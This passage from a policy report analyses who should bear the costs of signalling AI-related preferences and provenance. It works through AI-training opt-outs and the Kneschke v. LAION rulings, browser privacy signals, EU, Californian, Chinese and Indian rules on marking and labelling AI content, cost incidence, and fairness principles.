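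A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the cost of communicating consent or refusal. Of 1,000,000 small websites, 300,000 have owners who object to AI training, and each of these owners loses $5 if a developer uses her work anyway. The other 700,000 sites are each worth $1 to developers. Refusing crawlers by name costs an owner $4 worth of time, and only a quarter of the objectors know how. Asking an owner for permission costs a developer $3. If the hosting company offers a switch or puts the question on the owner's screen, responding costs her $0.10, and 90% of those who need to respond do so.

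In the last arrangement, half the objectors have written a refusal in ordinary language. An AI reads each site at a cost of $0.05. It misses 5% of the refusals and wrongly detects one on 5% of the sites whose owners don't object.

| Arrangement | Effort | Unwanted use | Useful material lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner opts out, crawler by crawler | $300,000 | $1,125,000 | $0 | $1,425,000 |
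| Owner opts out with the host's switch | $27,000 | $150,000 | $0 | $177,000 |
| Developer must ask each owner | $0 | $0 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Host asks every owner for permission | $90,000 | $0 | $70,000 | $160,000 |
| Developer infers wishes from text | $50,000 | $787,500 | $35,000 | $872,500 |

The default matters a lot when communicating is expensive. No developer will spend $3 to ask for something worth $1, so the permission rule loses the useful material. Here, that loss still costs less than an opt-out that most objectors can't use. If an unwanted use did only $1 of harm, nobody would spend $4 to prevent it, and the crawler-by-crawler opt-out would cost $300,000, less than the permission rule. The two rules cost the same when an unwanted use does about $2.33 of harm.

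When the host makes it easy to state a preference, the default hardly affects the total, much as Coase would have predicted. But it still determines who loses when people don't respond. Under the opt-out, 30,000 people who object have their work used for training, while under the permission rule, developers miss 70,000 sites whose owners wouldn't have minded. The figures also assume that every developer obeys the flags, which makes the flags that crawlers are most likely to ignore look better than they are.

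In December 2024 the British government proposed an opt-out much like the EU's, combined with more disclosure by developers. Of those who answered the consultation's online survey, 3% supported that option and 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Creators had more reason to reply than people who might benefit from future AI products, so the survey is better evidence of creators' anger than of the total cost. Parliament then tried to settle the choice by requiring the government to assess the economic effects of four options: keeping the law as it was, requiring licences, a broad exception for data mining, and an exception with an opt-out. The assessment had to include the effects on individuals and small firms.

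The assessment came out in March 2026 with a report in which the government dropped its preference for the opt-out without choosing an alternative. It wanted better evidence before changing the law. The missing evidence includes how much a small creator loses from an unwanted use and how much a developer loses without her work, which are two of the numbers that decide the hypothetical example.

### What counts as machine-readable

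Courts in Europe have had to decide how an owner must express an opt-out. The leading case began in 2021, when LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website to check whether it matched its description. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading.

Kneschke lost in Hamburg in September 2024 because the court found that LAION was doing scientific research, for which the directive has a separate exception with no opt-out. Under the judgment, as translated in Pesch (2025), *The case of LAION*, building a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies later use it commercially. An owner's flag therefore can't keep her picture out of a research dataset. A company that then copies the picture for its own training still needs its own exception, but the owner may have no way of knowing it made the copy.

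The first court also suggested that ordinary language might be machine-readable, since AI can read it. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025, holding that a machine must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to leave the work out automatically. The agency's terms didn't mention data mining, so a machine would have had to understand what they implied. Kneschke had to prove that technology that could reliably do this was widely available in late 2021, and Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* reports that he failed to.

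Other courts have disagreed about how easy a reservation should be to process. Open Future describes a 2024 Amsterdam ruling that software must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. It also describes an October 2025 Danish ruling that a ban in the policy of a publicly accessible web page could be enough. Neither case concerned AI training. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reports that Germany's highest civil court heard Kneschke's appeal on September 3, 2026, and will rule on December 17.

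The Hamburg test changes with technology, so the same terms might count as machine-readable if a company downloaded the picture today. As reading terms gets easier for software, the test shifts work from owners to developers, as the least-cost-avoider rule recommends. But it also makes the law hard to predict. An owner who relies on a sentence in her terms has to prove what software could do on the day of the download, and small creators can rarely pay for an expert to show this. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the owner has to supply the machine-readable reservation and the user has to prove that it complied. A published list of accepted flags would leave both sides with less to prove. The European Commission consulted on such a list in late 2025, for developers that have to follow the EU's AI Act.

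### When silence can mean consent

Today's models can understand a sentence like "please don't train AI on my drawings." Finding a refusal in a website's terms should cost a few cents, about as much as checking a document for signs of AI, or somewhat more if the terms are long. A large developer can easily afford this. Terms of service restricted nine times as much of C4 as robots.txt did, so a developer that read only the flags would miss most of the refusals that owners had already written.

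Flags may still be necessary. LAION argued on appeal that software needs agreed terms to classify a restriction without mistakes, and the agency's ban on automated downloading is an example. The agency might have been refusing data mining, or only trying to keep its servers from overloading. A good model could identify both readings but not determine which one the agency meant. It also couldn't determine whether Kneschke agreed, because the agency wrote the terms. Flags share this second problem. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, not whether it is the server operator's or someone else's.

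The larger problem is that many owners write nothing. Suppose a share o of owners object, a share s of those objectors have expressed it, and nobody else has. The share of silent owners who object is then

o(1 − s)/(o(1 − s) + (1 − o))

An artist's silence is informative about consent only when refusing is easy and artists know they can refuse. If 70% of artists object to AI training on their work but only a quarter of the objectors manage to say so, 64% of the silent artists also object. A developer that treated silence as consent would be wrong about most of them, however well its model could read. If 95% of the objectors said so, only about 10% of the silent artists would object, and silence would be decent evidence of consent.

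The AIPREF draft treats silence as "unknown", lets each developer choose a default, and doesn't require developers to follow even an explicit refusal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter about personal data, and doesn't count silence or inactivity as consent. But companies can instead claim a legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. Meta did this in 2025 when it began training on European users' public posts and let them opt out by submitting an objection form. A court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

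Publishing work online is weaker evidence of consent to AI training than to search listing, and mistakes about training are harder to correct. Someone who publishes a web page presumably wants people to find it, so a search engine can reasonably take silence as permission to list the page, and can remove it the next day if they complain. An artist who publishes a drawing to attract commissions may not have considered that it could be used to train a competitor, and a developer can't easily remove one drawing from a trained model.

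A developer could use inference only to exclude work. If its model finds a probable refusal, the developer leaves the work out, and if it finds nothing, the developer follows whatever the law requires for silent owners. It would not use a friendly tone or an open comments page to overrule a flag. Some owners who don't mind would lose an audience or a fee, but they can correct the mistake by giving explicit permission. In the hypothetical example, even this use of inference isn't worthwhile once hosts provide a switch, because reading every site would prevent another $71,250 of unwanted use but cost $85,000 in reading and wrongly excluded sites.

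Europe's top court will soon have to consider whether news publishers implicitly consent to chatbots drawing on their pages, in a case that the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought over Google's Gemini. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he did examine implied consent. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he concluded that retrieving and reusing articles for answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Putting an article online therefore can't amount to consent in every case. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the circumstances are when answers let readers skip the article and when scraping gets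 past a paywall. The facts in an article remain free for anyone to use. The opinion is advice, and the court might not follow it.

### Saying no, or naming a price

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. He asks whether the weaker side can refuse effectively. A flag lets a publisher do so only if refusing one use leaves the others intact. If a newspaper would lose its place in search results by keeping its articles out of AI answers, it would probably leave the flag unset, and the unset flag would reflect how much it depends on search rather than what it thinks of AI. Rijo reports that the new training token won't affect rankings at Google or Bing, so refusing training, at least, should carry no such penalty.

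Some publishers that refuse AI companies access to their content would allow it if they were paid. Under pay-per-crawl schemes, a website charges for each fetch, and the website or its hosting company can count the fetches. But one fetch may supply a million answers or none. Rijo reported that in September 2026 Google began paying publishers for each use of their content in its AI answers. Payment per use is closer to what the content is worth, but only Google knows how often it has used an article. The publisher has to trust Google's count or pay for an audit.

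A legislature can require the party that has those numbers to share them. In another November opinion, on a Belgian law, Szpunar accepted that a country may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out a fee. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), the services would have to disclose only what is necessary, and publishers would have to keep it confidential. He also said that publishers must remain free to refuse a licence or grant one for free. Such a rule helps small publishers most, because large ones can demand the figures in their contracts.

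### Moving the work into the browser

People face the same chore as website owners, but they must repeat it for every company that might sell their personal data. Global Privacy Control reduces this to one setting. Once a user turns it on, her browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to each request, and California law requires the businesses it covers to treat that as a request not to sell or share her personal data. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal.

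Ayres mentions an older version of the idea, the do-not-call list in the United States. Telemarketers may call a household by default, but a household can opt out of calls from all of them with one entry on the list. This works because telemarketers have to check the list, so the household doesn't need to know who they are.

When California passed the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025, Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo had a setting for sending the privacy signal, while users of Chrome or Safari had to find and install an extension. From January 1, 2027, the act requires every company that makes a browser to include an easy-to-find setting. If ten million Californians would otherwise each have spent two minutes opting out at each of 100 websites, the setting saves them about 33 million hours. Because only a handful of firms have to build it, and each only once, they are clearly the least-cost avoiders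 for sending the signal. The act doesn't hold them responsible for websites that ignore the signal.

Under the act, people still have to turn the setting on, so the default favours the companies that sell data. The signal covers only selling and sharing data. That may include a forum selling its users' posts to an AI developer, but generally not the forum training its own model on them. The signal also doesn't help a photographer who wants to keep her published pictures out of training.

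A similar rule for AI training could apply to hosting companies and portfolio sites, which already control the robots.txt files that most artists can't edit. Each would have to ask its customers once, in plain words, whether developers may train on their work, and then write the answer in every format the main crawlers read. Squarespace's switch shows this is feasible, and its 17% take-up suggests the law should require hosts to ask instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu.

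## How laws divide the duty to mark and label AI content

California's browser rule assigns the work to the few companies that can do it most cheaply. Duties for marking AI content are harder to assign, because a mark passes through several companies before a viewer can use it. The European Union, California, China and India all require AI providers to put a machine-readable mark in at least some of their output, but they differ on who must preserve the mark, read it and tell the viewer.

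The table compares Article 50 of the EU's AI Act with California's AI Transparency Act (as amended in October 2025), China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, and India's February 2026 amendments to its rules for online intermediaries.

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers | Providers with over 1 million monthly users; makers of new recording devices from 2028 | Providers; platforms add their own metadata | Services that let users create synthetic media |
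| Who must label visibly | Deployers, for deepfakes and some public-interest text | Providers offer users a label; large platforms show provenance data from 2027 | Providers, users who post, and platforms | Creation services and large social platforms |
| Who must preserve the mark | No general duty on platforms | Large platforms from 2027 | Nobody may maliciously remove it | Creation services may not let users remove it |
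| Who must detect | Providers, for their own marks | Providers, for their own output; large platforms read standard provenance data from 2027 | Platforms, including traces in unmarked content | Large social platforms, to check users' declarations |
| Main exemptions | Standard editing; private users and editor-reviewed text, from labelling only | Text; smaller providers and platforms | Visible label, if a user asks for its removal and accepts the duty to label | Text; routine editing in good faith |
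| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | Penalties under existing laws | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
| In force | August 2, 2026, with a later date for older systems | August 2, 2026 for providers | September 1, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

### Marking and checking in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires the provider to mark its AI system's output and make it detectable. The provider is the least-cost avoider whenever it runs the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark without a means of detecting it does not comply. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission expects regulators to read the law.

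A voluntary EU code of practice, published on June 10, 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply. For most files, it asks for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because one may survive when the other is lost. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that plain text needs only one layer of marking, since it can't carry metadata. Companies must normally offer their detectors for free. A smaller provider may charge a user whose volume of requests becomes a burden, but regulators, journalists, researchers and civil society groups always get free access.

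The rules are weaker on who starts the check. Article 50 requires companies to inform people by the time of "first exposure". For machine-readable marks, the European Commission takes this to mean when someone opens the detector to verify the content. A viewer who never becomes suspicious therefore learns nothing from the mark, even if everyone has complied. People rarely check, according to Google's figures.

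Readers may not be able to check whether a text carries an AI mark, because the code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts. This protects people from false accusations, but providers then pay for marks that ordinary readers can't detect.

The code addresses the cost of using many separate detectors by requiring its signatories to adopt a shared solution for detecting watermarks by February 2, 2027. Until common standards exist, the guidelines allow a company to use its own detector if it works with other companies' detectors. Newsrooms would benefit most if the shared solution also covered text.

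The guidelines exempt source code, spelling corrections and translations from marking, and count translation as standard editing. Summaries and substantial rewriting need marks. Claude's watermark covers translations anyway, presumably because marking everything is easier than working out which requests are exempt.

Open-source systems are not generally exempt from the duty to mark. A company that builds an image generator on an open model and offers it under its own name has to mark the output, while a developer that releases only the model does not. This fits the least-cost-avoider rule fairly well, because the company running the generator controls its output. The European Commission encourages model developers to build marking into their models where they can, which would spare many smaller companies the same engineering work.

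### Who has to tell the viewer

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes visibly. They can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because a viewer would need software to detect it. Both companies therefore disclose the same fact, the provider to machines and the deployer to people. The deployer also knows where the content will appear and who will see it. An advertising agency knows whether viewers will take its picture for a photograph of the real product, but the maker of the image generator usually doesn't.

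The provider could still make labelling cheaper. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the code encourages, but does not require, providers to let users add a visible label from within the generator. If the provider built this feature once, its customers would not each have to design a label and find a way to attach it.

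The definition of a deepfake also covers subjects that don't exist, as long as they plausibly could and viewers could take them for real. Under the guidelines, for example, a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label, but a company's lifelike avatar of its chief executive does. Deployers have to judge the cases in between. They may label too much or too little, but they have better information for the judgement than anyone else involved.

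AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to check the substance, including the facts, and not just the spelling. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. It makes sense if the main danger is false information, because an editor who checks the facts has already reduced that danger. The proposal by Knott and colleagues makes no exception for reviewed text.

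The exception can also make two signals appear to conflict. If a newspaper publishes an AI-written article without a label after a proper review, the text may still carry the provider's watermark. Someone with access to the detector might find the watermark and wrongly accuse the newspaper of hiding something. A detector could prevent this mistake by displaying a note next to each result that the law doesn't require a label on reviewed text.

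### The private uploader and the platform

If a private person in France uses an AI tool to make a realistic flood video like the Gordon's Bay clip and posts it for fun, the tool's provider has to mark the file. The person doesn't have to label the video, because the AI Act exempts people acting for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission applies this exemption even to deepfakes spread on social media. An influencer who regularly earns money from her posts does have to label her deepfakes.

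It makes sense not to fine millions of private users, who may not know the rules and would be expensive to police. But by the least-cost-avoider rule, the exemption works only if someone else tells viewers. The platform is the obvious candidate because it can read the provider's mark once for everyone. However, the AI Act doesn't count a platform as a deployer when it only distributes what others have made. The guidelines "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but don't require them to. If the platform strips the mark from the flood video, viewers get no warning and nobody has broken Article 50.

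Defenders of this arrangement can point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to elections. The Act lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the possible measures. It also covers fakes made without AI, an advantage over Article 50. But a platform can choose other measures, and smaller platforms don't have these duties.

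Platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act suggest that they label synthetic media much less often than they remove it or make it less visible. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) examined 153 million decisions reported in the category "Synthetic Media" from September 2023 to April 2026. About 130 million were decisions to remove content, 19 million to make it less visible, and only 1.4 million, or about 0.9%, to label it. Platforms took 98% of the decisions on their own initiative, so they could evidently look for such content without waiting for complaints.

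Sekwenz points out that platforms may apply labels that they don't report in this database, and may have removed some of the posts for reasons unrelated to AI, so these figures don't establish that platforms label only 0.9% of AI content. They still show why a general duty to reduce risk is a poor substitute for a duty to preserve marks, because a platform can remove millions of harmful posts and still strip the provenance data from the flood video.

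Suppliers can also lose a mark when each assumes that another is handling it. DLA Piper describes three competent suppliers in a chain, each sure that another has dealt with the label. The code leaves each provider and deployer responsible for its own duties even if it buys the technology from someone else. DLA Piper advises companies to write the division of work into their contracts. This can work between a software company and its business customers, but it doesn't help with the flood video, because neither the uploader nor the viewers can negotiate with the platform.

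Article 50 leaves a similar gap for AI agents. Under the guidelines, an agent dealing directly with people must disclose that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. This duty doesn't cover communication between machines that isn't meant to reach people. An agent that emails a shop assistant therefore has to identify itself, but one that only loads pages and clicks buttons in an online store probably doesn't. Article 50 would not settle the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over Comet.

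### Which systems had until December

Official and legal summaries give different start dates for marking. The law firm Philip Lee gives December 2, 2026 as the date for machine-readable marks in general. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page mentions both marking and labelling, then gives AI systems already on the market until December, which could suggest that deployers had extra time too.

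The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, gave the later date only to generative systems placed on the market before August 2, 2026, and only for the provider's duties under Article 50(2). The guidelines describe the same limits.

| Duty | System on the market before August 2, 2026 | System launched on or after August 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider marks output and makes it detectable | December 2, 2026 | From launch |
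| Provider tells people they are dealing with an AI | August 2, 2026 | From launch |
| Deployer labels deepfakes and public-interest text | August 2, 2026 | From first use |

From August to December, a business that used an older generator could have had to label a deepfake by hand while the generator's maker did not yet have to add the hidden mark. The extra time went to the maker, which could act most cheaply. That may have been reasonable, since adding a mark to an existing product takes engineering, while the business could type a caption. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission had proposed six months of extra time, until February 2, 2027. The final law allowed four months.

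Companies don't have to go back and mark or label deepfakes made before August 2. The rule is different for text, so a company that generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it unless an editor had reviewed it.

### What the official cost figures cover

The Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act is of little use for estimating what the marking duty costs. It accompanied the 2021 proposal, which would have required users of AI systems to disclose deepfakes but did not require providers to mark their output. Legislators added the marking duty later.

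The omnibus came with a much larger figure. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that the proposed measures could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That estimate covers the whole digital package, which also changes data and cybersecurity rules, so it doesn't isolate marking either. A four-month delay would account for little of it, because the delay mostly postpones the cost of marking.

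The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that such estimates are one-sided, since other losses could outweigh the savings. In the earlier worked comparison, dropping the marks would save providers $200 but cause viewers another $7,000 of harm, which an estimate of administrative costs alone would leave out.

Article 50 requires solutions only as far as they are technically feasible, taking account of the type of content, the cost of implementation and the state of the art. Under this provision, the guidelines accept metadata alone for a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the car, and exempt some technical documents that stay inside a company. Few people could be misled in these cases, so a second mark would prevent little harm. A useful official estimate for platforms would likewise compare the cost of keeping marks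 with the harm from losing them.

### Early compliance in the EU

The Commission judged the code adequate on July 8, 2026, and the board of national representatives that advises on the AI Act agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By November 18, the European Commission's list (2026) had grown to 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both.

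The providers that signed the code include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so it covers companies that produce a large share of AI content. Adobe, Luma, Midjourney and xAI did not sign. They must still obey Article 50 if they offer generators in the EU, but they have to show their compliance in some other way. Whether a company signed is therefore only weak evidence of whether it marks its content. In the September audit of social platforms, Adobe's files carried signed records, while Luma's had only a visible mark. Luma would have had until December 2 to add a machine-readable mark to any system on the EU market before August.

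The same audit took place seven weeks after Article 50 began to apply. Most of the files that platforms failed to label already had a machine-readable mark, so more enforcement against providers would not have helped with those files. The AI Act did not require the platforms to read the marks. Meta and Google have promised in the code to mark what their generators make, but this doesn't commit Instagram or YouTube to showing the marks that other providers add.

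### California adds the platforms and the cameras

California's law comes closest to giving each company in the chain its own standard of care, as Varian recommends when the result depends on the weakest link. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. These licensing rules use the provider's bargaining power over its customers, as Calabresi's last fallback suggests.

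From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when this data reliably indicates that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly removing it. A large platform that received the flood video with a valid signed record would have to tell its viewers about the record. The rule would help less with a file marked only with a company's private watermark, because a platform can't be expected to read the watermark without the detector.

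California is also the only one of the four to deal with genuine recordings. Makers will have to build signed capture information into cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale there from 2028, and turn it on by default, though users can turn it off. The maker is the least-cost avoider here, since a photographer can't add secure hardware to her own camera. The rule doesn't help people with older devices.

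The size thresholds save small companies work, but people can still get unmarked pictures by using a generator below the threshold. From 2027, California partly addresses this by prohibiting websites that host AI systems for download from knowingly offering generators that don't add the required disclosures. The law also doesn't cover text, where marks are least reliable.

California's penalty is far smaller than the EU's. At one violation a day, a company would owe California about $1.8 million after a year. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. Both laws penalise the failure to act rather than the resulting harm, so they work like the fines that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer when nobody knows each party's exact costs. But a fine changes behaviour only if it exceeds what the company saves by ignoring the duty, and $1.8 million may be less than a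 large platform would save.

### China and India ask platforms to look for more

China's measures give nearly everyone a duty. Providers add visible labels where the public could be confused, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. People who post AI content have to declare it. The platform then works through three steps:

- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
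- If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
- If neither does, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

The platform also writes its own name or code into the metadata, much as TikTok already adds its AI label to downloaded files.

These duties partly overlap, since a single video may get a label from its provider, a declaration from its uploader and another label from the platform. The overlap is useful when one of them fails, and it costs little when the process is automated. If the file already carries a valid mark, the user's declaration is the best step to drop, because it takes a person's time and gives the platform no new information.

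The three labels also show viewers how strong the evidence is. Whether a platform should search unmarked items depends largely on how much a false accusation hurts its victim. If a platform wrongly labels a photographer's picture, the word "suspected" probably does her less damage than a flat statement that the picture is fake. It can still harm her, though, and viewers may not notice the difference in wording. The measures set no maximum error rate for the search, so a platform could comply while using a poor detector.

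A user in China can ask for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. These records help investigators trace fakes, but they could also expose dissidents. Under the EU's guidelines, by contrast, companies should not process information about a file's creator for the purpose of marking.

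India gives the central role to social platforms with at least five million registered users. Before publishing a post, these platforms must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the post if it is. Services that create synthetic media must also label it and add permanent metadata as far as technically feasible. The rules cover audio and visual content, but not text by itself.

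A platform that asks uploaders whether their content is AI-made will still have to verify most of the answers. It can usually accept a "yes", since few people gain by pretending that their work is AI-made, but it has to check every "no". If the uploaders of half of the 200,000 AI items in the worked comparison told the truth, the platform would still have 900,000 items to check. Reading the providers' marks first would reduce that number at little cost, so India's rules will work best if platforms preserve the metadata that the rules require creation services to add.

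A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through can lose its legal protection against claims over what users post, but it faces no matching penalty for labelling a genuine video as synthetic. A cautious platform would therefore set its detector to flag too much. An appeal with a deadline, and a penalty for ignoring it, would make the platform take account of users whose genuine content it wrongly labels.

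## Who ends up paying, and whether that is fair

The law imposes duties and fines on particular companies, but those companies may not bear the cost for long. Economists call the way a cost is finally divided its incidence. An AI provider that has to mark its output may pass the cost on to its customers, or to its shareholders through lower profits. The provider may even gain if the duty hurts smaller rivals enough.

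### Where the bill goes

Suppose image generators sell for $20 a month, and a new duty costs their makers $1 a month for each subscriber. The price rises by b, and the amount makers keep per subscriber after paying for the duty falls by s, where b + s = $1. Customers buy less at the higher price, makers offer less for the lower return, and the market settles where these two reductions are equal.

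Elasticities measure how strongly each side responds. If demand has an elasticity of 1, a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 1%. If supply has an elasticity of 3, a 1% fall in the makers' return cuts the amount they offer by 3%. Taking both as positive numbers, the reductions are equal when the demand elasticity times b equals the supply elasticity times s. It follows that

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

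Here customers bear 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of the dollar. They pay $20.75, the makers keep $19.75, and sales fall by 3.75%. If the elasticities were reversed, customers would bear only 25%. The side that can more easily do without the sale bears less of the dollar, no matter which side has to hand it over.

The formula assumes competing sellers and a cost that grows with each sale. Watermarking fits this poorly, because most of the work is engineering that a company does once per model. This one-off cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve another customer, so at first it mostly reduces profits. Prices may rise later if some competitors leave the market. The owner of a free chatbot can instead pass on the cost by showing more advertisements or lowering usage limits.

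A rule can also leave people worse off without charging them anything. In an example by Wu and colleagues, a platform that required AI labels earned more while its creators earned less. The researchers question whether such rules can last when creators bear the costs.

### Small firms and open-source projects

Suppose compliance costs every provider $200,000 a year, whatever its size, for engineers, lawyers and a detector that stays online. That is 2 cents per customer for a provider with 10 million customers and $20 per customer for one with 10,000. The smaller provider can't raise its price by $20 when the larger one sells the same thing and has raised its price by only 2 cents. Its owners cover the cost until they sell or close, and many of its customers then move to the larger company, which may earn more from them than it spends on compliance. So support from large providers is poor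 evidence that a duty is cheap for everyone.

An open-source project often has no customers to charge, so its volunteers do the work unpaid. If testing and paperwork for a provenance standard took 300 hours, three volunteers who each gave five hours a week would do no other work on the project for 20 weeks. Using free code can reduce the programming they have to do, but not the testing.

Signing is also harder for volunteers, because they can't hide a secret key in a program that anyone may inspect and change. They can run a server that signs files for users, which costs money every month, or leave each user to get a certificate. If they do neither, the burden falls on photographers who can't afford a commercial program, because their edited pictures arrive without a complete record.

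Developers who publish AI models face a similar risk. The EU's marking duty doesn't apply to those who only release a model, but California's rule for download sites could affect them indirectly, because a site may refuse to host a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures.

### Four ideas of fairness

The least-cost-avoider rule is meant to minimize total cost. Courts and philosophers have also asked who ought to bear that cost, and four of their answers matter most for signals.

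One view of fairness is that whoever creates a risk should pay for it. In Rylands v. Fletcher (1868), the House of Lords made a mill owner pay for a flood from his reservoir into a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. The legal philosopher George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people owe compensation when they expose others to greater risks than they face in return.

Weil's *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* gives an economic argument for the same principle. Under Hand's formula, a driver who takes every worthwhile precaution owes nothing if he hits someone anyway. The pedestrian bears that loss, so the driver has too little reason to drive less or choose a smaller car. If he had to pay no matter how careful he was, he would consider both. An AI provider that marks every video is in the same position. Some people will strip the marks,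 and if the provider's only duty is to mark, the viewers they deceive bear the loss. A provider that owed something for those losses might think harder about releasing a tool that makes realistic news footage.

This principle and the least-cost rule both make the provider pay when it runs its own model, because it creates the risk and can mark the output at the lowest cost. The two can give different results for platforms, because a platform that didn't make the fake may still be able to preserve the fake's mark for less than anyone else could prevent the harm. Weil accepts a limit, since victims who were sure of full compensation would have less reason to be careful. When neither side was careless, he would divide the loss according to how much each contributed to the risk.

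Another principle is that whoever benefits should pay. In Halsall v. Brizell (1957), an English court held that homeowners who wanted to use their estate's roads and drains had to contribute to the upkeep. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart had argued two years earlier that people who gain from others' cooperation owe a fair share in return. This principle supports charging AI providers for a shared detection service in proportion to their output, which also fits the least-cost rule. But it could also support charging teachers, who would use the service. A teacher gains from a detector only because her students can now hand in AI essays, so she is no better off than she was before chatbots.

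A third answer is that each party should pay according to its means. Adam Smith wanted people to pay taxes in proportion to their abilities, and Finnish courts scale some fines to the offender's income. This principle is more useful for deciding who should fund the work than who should do it. Google can afford to check pictures from every small website, but each site could probably keep the marks on its own files for less.

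Nobody should have to pay just to keep what they already had. In LeRoy Fibre v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway (1914), a company had stacked flax on its own land near a railway, and sparks from a carelessly run engine burned it. The railway argued that the company should have kept the flax further away, but the US Supreme Court held that the railway's wrongdoing could not limit what the company did on its own land. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Hart's argument on the related ground that a group can't give someone a benefit she never asked for and then demand payment.

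This principle clashes most directly with the least-cost rule. If moving the flax had cost less than fixing the engine, the rule would have favoured moving it. Coase treated the two sides' claims as symmetrical, while the court began from what the landowner was entitled to do. Several demands in this report resemble the railway's. People used to believe photographers who had no signed record, shoppers could enter a store without proving they were human, and artists could publish without learning how to refuse AI training.

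The principle's weakness is that almost anyone can appeal to it. Amazon can say its store used to have no AI agents, and AI companies can say they used to crawl the web freely. Only some of these starting points deserve protection. The case for protection is strongest for ordinary freedoms that nearly everyone relies on, such as walking down a street.

### Lights on cars or beacons on people

Driverless cars raise the same question. A marking light would show people that a car was driving itself, and a radio beacon would show the car where a person was. Either device might prevent the same collision, but the company pays for the light, while the pedestrian has to carry the beacon.

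Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021, and 86% agreed that it must be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. Support was much lower among 80 experts. The report puts the share of experts who agreed at 46% and, elsewhere, the share who rejected the idea at 61%, but these figures can't both be right. Stilgoe (2025), in the survey's data record, *Driverless Futures*, explains that most earlier surveys had treated people as possible customers, whereas this one asked them as citizens. That suits a question about sharing the road, because pedestrians have to deal with self-driving cars whether or not they would ever buy a ride in one.

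Regulators are still deciding whether to require the light. According to TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), experts from France and Japan supported lamps that both pedestrians and police could see from every side. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a draft specification for a UN rule, made turquoise lamps compulsory at the front and rear. A later working draft on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, makes the lamps optional but sets requirements for any that are fitted. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that the American proposal of October 2026 also leaves the choice to manufacturers. Under that proposal, a car could carry four to eight steady cyan lamps, lit only when nobody had to watch the road.

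Optional lamps have the same weakness as optional AI labels. A pedestrian who saw no lamp couldn't conclude that a person was driving.

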